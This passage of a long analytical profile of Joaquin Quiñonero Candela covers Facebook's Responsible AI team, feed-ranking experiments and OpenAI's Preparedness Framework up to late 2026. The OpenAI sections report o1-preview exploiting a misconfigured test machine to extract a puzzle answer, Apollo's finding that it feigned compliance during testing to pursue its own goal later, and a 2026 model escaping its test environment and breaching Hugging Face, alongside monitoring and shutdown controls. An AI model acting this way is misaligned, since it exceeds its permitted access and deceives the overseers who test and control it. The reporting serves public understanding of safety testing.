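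Hao has less evidence about why Zuckerberg wanted the team to work on bias. On 29 August 2018, as Republicans accused technology companies of suppressing conservatives, a tweet by Donald Trump helped spread the hashtag #StopTheBias. Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela on 20 September, for the first time since the lab began. In the profile, Hao states as fact that the team stayed focused on bias because Kaplan and Zuckerberg worried about alienating conservatives. She was more cautious in interviews. She told Conover that Facebook had never admitted that anti-conservative bias came up at the meeting, and that she had drawn her conclusion from the timing. She told Hickey she wasn't sure whether they had explicitly discussed #StopTheBias. In both interviews she said the meeting came about a week after the tweet, but by the dates in the profile it was three weeks.

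Rachad Alao, the engineering director of Responsible AI, said on the record that leaders had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work on bias. But he joined in April 2019, so his statement is evidence that leaders applied pressure, not of what Zuckerberg said at the meeting.

Facebook had other reasons to work on bias. It was running thousands of models and had tested almost none of them for bias. Within months of the meeting, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused the company of discriminating in how it showed housing ads. Schroepfer also expected Congress to regulate algorithmic discrimination. Hao told Conover that members of the team saw a chance to use the same tools against racial and gender bias. These motives make the tweet less important as an explanation, though the lawsuit and the expected laws support Hao's broader argument that Facebook tends to act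 when it fears regulation.

Facebook denied that it had worked on bias to protect its growth or to prepare for regulation. A spokesperson told Hao that the company had set up the team because it was the right thing to do. This explains why Facebook created the team in April 2018, but not why the team's priorities changed that September.

Schroepfer gave the company's official response. According to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Facebook Google and the tension between profits and fairness*, he called the profile's core narrative incorrect but didn't dispute its facts. Hao told Conover that Schroepfer was afraid the profile would convince people that AI bias wasn't a real problem, and was upset by what he saw as an attack on the Responsible AI team. She said she hadn't attacked the team, and had described its members as well-intentioned people whose hands were tied.

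VentureBeat also reports that Hao and her editor reviewed LeCun's complaints and found no factual errors. They were checking their own work, and the magazine did correct the line about Kaplan and clarify when Alao had joined. But the tweets that The Next Web quotes don't identify any statement as false. The DeepLearning.AI summary adds that LeCun thought the profile misrepresented how Facebook ranks content and Quiñonero Candela's role, but it doesn't say how.

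### Optional tests and other teams' jobs

Hao's report that fairness testing was largely optional is consistent with what Facebook published soon afterwards. On 31 March 2021, six days after the hearing, Kloumann and Tannen wrote in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone* that Fairness Flow was "available to product teams across Facebook". They didn't mention Hao or claim that teams had to use it.

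Hao cites no document or named source for her statement that pay depended on engagement and growth. In her account of the incentives, employees' salaries and performance reviews depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop any that leaders resisted. In *Why Facebook’s Responsible A.I. Team Needs to Be Able to Lose Money* (2021), Hunter Walk, who used to lead YouTube's consumer product team, recalls making a similar choice. When Google asked the team to bring in more money, he took people off a project to improve YouTube's often abusive comments, because comments weren't tied to any of the company's main metrics.

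Walk suggested letting the Responsible AI team give up to a set amount of revenue each year without justifying each decision. He admitted that this might encourage other teams to leave all responsibility to that team, or to recover the lost revenue in ways that caused new harm.

Hao got a full list of Facebook's projects on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation from its spokespeople to find out whether anyone else was working on the ranking problem. She concluded that no team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. A spokesperson said this was because Facebook divided the work among teams that knew each part of the platform. But Schroepfer had told her that Facebook creates a dedicated team when a problem is important and poorly understood, and by that reasoning misinformation should have had one too.

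Facebook also pointed to its progress in detecting hate speech. According to *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, the company said AI had flagged around 95% of the hate speech it removed between July and September 2020. That figure doesn't include hate speech that Facebook failed to remove, so it can't show how much hate speech the ranking models were still promoting.

Hao last interviewed Quiñonero Candela, with Entin also on the call, a month after rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She asked what role Facebook had played in the riot and whether it changed his team's task. He started talking about diversity in the company's AI teams, and when she asked again, he said it was "an extremely difficult question". She asked why his team hadn't looked at changing the ranking models to reduce misinformation and extremism. He said that this was other teams' job and that his team couldn't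 study everything. When she asked if it might do so in future, he agreed vaguely that such questions would fall within its scope.

He also said people were often unfair to treat AI as "the culprit", because lies and hate speech would spread on Facebook with or without it. Hao asked whether he really believed algorithms had done nothing to change the problem. "I don't know," he said. "That's my honest answer. Honest to God. I don't know."

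Neither VentureBeat nor The Next Web quotes Quiñonero Candela responding to the published profile. His point about his team's capacity is reasonable, but if Hao was right about the list of projects, no team was responsible for the work he assigned to others.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Studies published since then have tested whether changing a feed affects what people see and whether it affects what they think. During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers from Meta (then called Facebook) ran several experiments on users who had agreed to take part. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 23,377 people. The academics had the final say over the analysis plan, and Meta couldn't block publication.

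For three months, Nyhan and colleagues pushed down posts from friends, groups and pages that shared a user's politics. These made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil content and less from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. But the two groups didn't differ detectably on any of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and even an effect of 0.12 would be small.

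*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) came closer to testing engagement ranking itself, by comparing the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, as Hao would expect, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. This counts against the claim that Facebook's ranking favoured false content, at least in 2020. But Zuckerberg had promised in 2018 to push borderline posts down the feed, so the usual feed may no longer have been maximising engagement alone.

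The newest-first feed didn't change political attitudes either, and neither did a feed with fewer reshared posts, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center podcast with Andy Guess, one of the researchers. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary in Nature by Garcia (2023), concludes that the results show the limits of trying to depolarise people by changing their feeds. The experiments can't rule out slower effects, because three months may not be long enough to undo years of polarisation. They also changed the feeds of only some users, so publishers and politicians still had the same reasons to post whatever the ordinary ranking rewarded.

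A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did change people's feelings by targeting hostile posts directly. Science published it in November 2025. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model, which looked for political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving these posts down the feed or adding more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

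Participants whose feeds had the posts pushed down saw 91% fewer of them than the control group and felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Participants who saw more of the posts felt 2.48 degrees colder than their control group. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change equals roughly three years of change in American polarisation. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys within the feed but not in those after the experiment. The researchers didn't measure how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

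The study shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about the other party, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking promotes them. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues think that engagement ranking probably amplifies hostile posts anyway, because it amplifies all political posts. This effect is weaker than the one Hao describes, though the study looked at a different platform.

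The changes to the feed had no statistically significant effect on engagement, which suggests that reducing hostility might hurt engagement less than Cox's task force feared. But participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, about a sixth less than the 4.96% in the control group. If that difference is real, a team at Facebook might have discarded the change because of the company's engagement test.

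The experiments give little evidence that changing a feed for a few months changes people's political opinions, but they show that it changes what people see and can change how they feel about the other party. Hao's claims about how Facebook behaved, including her report that fairness testing was largely optional, don't depend on this. Facebook didn't adopt most of the task force's proposals for reducing polarisation. The weaker evidence on opinions mainly affects how much the team's narrow focus mattered. A team with power over ranking might have done less about polarisation than Hao hoped, but it could still have reduced the spread of anti-vaccine posts. The evidence also makes Quiñonero Candela's "I don't know" a more reasonable answer about people's beliefs than about what Facebook was showing them, which the company's researchers had been studying since 2016.

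## Catastrophic-risk testing at OpenAI and his departure from it

At OpenAI, Quiñonero Candela took charge of tests that the company had promised to run on its most capable models before releasing them, whereas product teams at Facebook could skip the fairness test his group had built there. The OpenAI tests were part of Preparedness, the company's work on measuring and guarding against severe harm from those models, such as help with making a biological weapon.

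He took over the Preparedness team in July 2024 from Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor whom OpenAI had moved to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a report in The Information that the move came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with concerns about safety. The team already had a set of rules when Quiñonero Candela took over, and his deputy, Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, began managing its daily work, including the tests.

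### A release decision under the beta framework

OpenAI had published the rules in December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. They covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy (a model's ability to act, copy itself or improve itself without human direction). In each category, a model could rate low, medium, high or critical.

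For CBRN, a low-rated model is about as useful to a would-be attacker as a textbook or a search engine. A medium-rated model gives real help to experts who want to make a known weapon. A high-rated model extends that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, or lets an expert develop a new kind of threat. A critical-rated model lets anyone make a known weapon, lets an expert make an exceptionally dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without human involvement.

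The Preparedness team ran the same tests on each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI used the result without safeguards to decide how carefully to protect the model from theft. The result with safeguards determined what the company could do with the model. OpenAI could release a model rated medium or below, and it could keep developing, but not release, one rated high. It had to stop developing a model rated critical.

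The team sent its test results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI staff from different departments, which weighed them and settled on a risk level. OpenAI's leadership then made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI admitted in the beta that its descriptions of the levels above low were "speculative".

### The tests of o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, about two months after Quiñonero Candela took over. It was an early version of the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) published the test results in a system card, the report on safety tests that a laboratory issues with a model. SAG rated o1-preview medium for CBRN and persuasion, low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and medium overall, so OpenAI could release it. SAG gave the version with safeguards the same ratings as the version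 without them, "to err on the side of caution".

The CBRN rating depended on whether the model could help only experts or also novices. Biologists compared the model's answers to questions about making biological threats with answers from human experts, and preferred the model's for accuracy 72% of the time. Six other experts used the model for a week, and all of them found it more useful than the internet alone. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which met the definition of medium risk. It ruled out a high rating because a novice would still need hands-on laboratory skills that the model couldn't replace. The argument was reasonable, but OpenAI was still developing the laboratory studies that could test it.

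In the persuasion test, people rated arguments by the model and by users of a Reddit forum where members try to change each other's minds. They rated the model's argument more persuasive about 82% of the time. OpenAI considered this similar to ordinary human writing and well below the high level, which it had defined as the influence of someone who could sway a whole country.

In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of hacking puzzles written for high-school students, none of the college ones, and 2.5% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. The final version solved 43.0% of the high-school puzzles and 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI still rated its cybersecurity risk low, but the difference shows how much a model can change between the main tests and its release.

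In one puzzle, the program that o1-preview was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found that a configuration error had exposed the controls of the machine running the test, and used them to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. OpenAI called this harmless troubleshooting, but added that it showed "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning the model had acquired extra resources because they were useful for its task.

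OpenAI also invited outside testers, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Apollo gave o1-preview a goal and then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. In one version, the model learned that it would be deployed only if it complied with the developers. In the other, it learned that it was already deployed and that few people were watching. The model sometimes went along with the developers during testing so that it could pursue its own goal later. Apollo concluded that o1-preview had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming, but didn't believe it could cause a catastrophe that way. The situations were artificial and Apollo had strongly nudged the model towards its goal, so the results show what it could do but give little evidence of how often it would do it.

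METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own, received o1-preview on 3 September and had to finish testing it by 9 September. It found the model no better at working on its own than the best public model, but said it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what o1-preview could do. Many of the model's failures looked fixable with more time.

Quiñonero Candela discussed the results with The Verge (the surviving copy of the article is titled *Openai o1 model research safety alignment*). He said that current models couldn't, on their own, open bank accounts, acquire computer chips or take other actions that would seriously endanger society. "We know from model autonomy evaluations that we're not there yet," he said. He thought this was a reason to study the problem now, before models could do such things. METR's caution suggests that his judgement was sound for the models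 as tested, but that the tests didn't establish the limits of what the models could do.

After OpenAI launched the full o1 that December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that much of the data in the new system card didn't reflect the model OpenAI had released. He also argued that the model's scores were too poor to be a serious measure of its abilities.

### Version 2 of the framework

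OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that it was revising the framework. A spokesperson later told Obsolete that Quiñonero Candela "was really closely involved" in preparing the new version, which came out on 15 April. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the main reason for the revision was that OpenAI expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, and it would then have to rely on safeguards to release them safely. Models had so far been safe to release because they weren't capable enough to do such harm.

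The new version counts harm as severe if it would kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to undo. The three tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five others are research categories, where OpenAI studies the danger but sets no threshold for release. These include a model's ability to act alone over long periods, to underperform deliberately on tests, and to undermine its own safeguards.

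Two thresholds replace the four levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology, helping a novice make a known threat is High, and helping an expert create a highly dangerous new one is Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development of a Critical model. It hadn't yet worked out what the safeguards for Critical models would be, so it promised to halt development until it had.

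Before releasing a model, OpenAI now runs automated tests, which it can repeat quickly for each new model, and puts the results in a Capabilities Report. SAG uses this report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs slower testing by experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways it could cause severe harm and how well each protection works. SAG makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

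Applying the new rules to o1-preview's results shows what changed.

| Category in the beta | o1-preview's rating | Likely treatment under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Medium | Biology and chemistry below High; nuclear and radiological for research only |
| Persuasion | Medium | Outside the framework |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Below High |
| Model autonomy | Low | Self-improvement below High; other parts for research only |

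OpenAI could have released the model under either version. It says it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work. Both levels did allow release, but a published medium rating also gave outsiders a warning. In the o1-preview card, OpenAI had described the model's help to experts as a possible "leading indicator of future developments".

The treatment of safeguards changed more. Under the beta, the safeguarded model had to score medium or lower on the same tests. Version 2 replaces that required score with a judgement by SAG and the leadership. A model can remain High and still go on sale if they agree that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This lets OpenAI count protections that a test of the model alone would miss, such as monitoring accounts or restricting access.

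Some thresholds also changed. The beta rated a model high if it helped an expert develop a new but fairly weak biological threat, but the wording of both thresholds in version 2 does not cover such a model. The critical threshold for cybersecurity became easier to meet. In the beta, a model could reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", while in version 2 doing so in many well-defended critical systems is enough.

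OpenAI also added a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less when another company's model poses the same danger. The argument against it is that OpenAI then only has to do better than the least careful company.

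### Criticism of version 2

Persuasion was the most visible omission. In the beta, OpenAI had warned that a highly persuasive model "could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes". In version 2, it says it removed the category because persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and because many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will use other means, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. The first reason depends on the definition OpenAI chose, which a manipulated election may not meet because it may cause no deaths and no clearly measurable financial loss. The other measures deal mostly with misuse after release, whereas a high rating under the beta would have stopped the release.

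Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that the company had updated the framework but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Obsolete reports. He was referring to fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular subject. In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI had promised to test versions of a model fine-tuned for the kind of misuse in question, to find the worst the model could do. In version 2, it promises to test a version that rarely refuses requests, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it plans to release the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and retrain it.

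OpenAI's reason is that tests should match the access an attacker will have. Someone who can only send messages to a model can't retrain it, and if OpenAI later offers fine-tuning to customers, it has to review the risk again. This reasoning is fair for ordinary users but less convincing when applied to a thief who steals the weights and could retrain the model. The old test also gave OpenAI an idea of what its next models might do unaided. OpenAI's change log describes the new text as providing "more detail" about testing, which supports Adler's claim that OpenAI made the change "quietly".

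Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the standard for safeguards on High models was "super vague". He thought many of the proposed protections against misuse were sensible, but couldn't tell how much assurance would be enough.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues go further, sorting the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage or merely allow an action. They conclude that the policy calls for tests of only a small minority of AI risks, and that it allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does state flatly that it won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, but its leadership can reject SAG's advice and so decides whether the company has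 met that condition. OpenAI's stated protections against abuse of this power are the board committee, publication of the results, and the right of employees to report violations. These might expose a bad decision, but no policy that a company writes for itself and can change guarantees that it will make good ones.

Days before the new version appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices were still rigorous. Johannes Heidecke, whom The Decoder calls OpenAI's chief of preparedness, said automation had let the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can run faster, but they don't solve the problem METR had in 2024, when its staff needed more time to find out what a model could do with better tools.

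### Leaving Preparedness

Quiñonero Candela left the team about three weeks before version 2 came out. He revealed this the day before its release, in a cheerful LinkedIn post that began by announcing he was an intern. "After 11 years since my last commit, I'm back to building," he wrote. A commit is a change that a programmer saves to shared code. He explained that he had become a manager in 2009 and had drifted away from hands-on work. He had joined an OpenAI team applying AI to healthcare.

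Obsolete saw the move as part of a pattern. OpenAI had changed the head of Preparedness twice in under a year without announcing it, and many of its other senior safety staff had left, including Jan Leike, who had said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had reorganised, bringing all governance of these risks under SAG, which Sandhini Agarwal had chaired for two months, and dividing the testing and safeguards among several teams. The spokesperson said Quiñonero Candela was focusing on work he was "really excited about" and would probably stay involved in Preparedness in some way.

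These accounts can all be true. Agarwal was appointed before Quiñonero Candela moved, so Quiñonero Candela's old job may already have been shrinking when he decided to go back to programming. He doesn't complain about safety in his post, and nothing in Obsolete's report shows that he left over a disagreement. But his personal reasons don't explain why OpenAI left the public to learn from LinkedIn that the head of its catastrophic-risk work had changed jobs. A former employee told Obsolete that even staff found it hard to learn what the company had promised on safety and who was responsible for it.

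In May 2025 he co-authored HealthBench, a test that grades a model's answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. He became Head of Recruiting that summer. By February 2026 he had reportedly returned to technical work, the last role that OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* gives for him. That same month, OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, as Head of Preparedness.

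### The framework in late 2026

Version 2 had its hardest test in the summer of 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in another model, Astra.

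OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, while some Astra training continued under stricter isolation. OpenAI also began monitoring the model's internal activity at every step whenever Astra used tools. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alarm is false, and otherwise should pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

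OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against cyberattacks. The pauses are evidence that the framework places some real limits on OpenAI, though the release suggests that those limits are flexible. OpenAI had said in version 2 of the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the document, but it appears not to have published a third version by the end of November. It described the new safeguards in separate announcements instead.

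Who runs the work is again in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its duties among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, a spokesperson said the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, much as OpenAI had described the arrangement after Quiñonero Candela left.

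OpenAI has since extended its safety rules to earlier stages of a model's life. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, METR and two other organisations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if a model reaches the internet anyway. For research runs, it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
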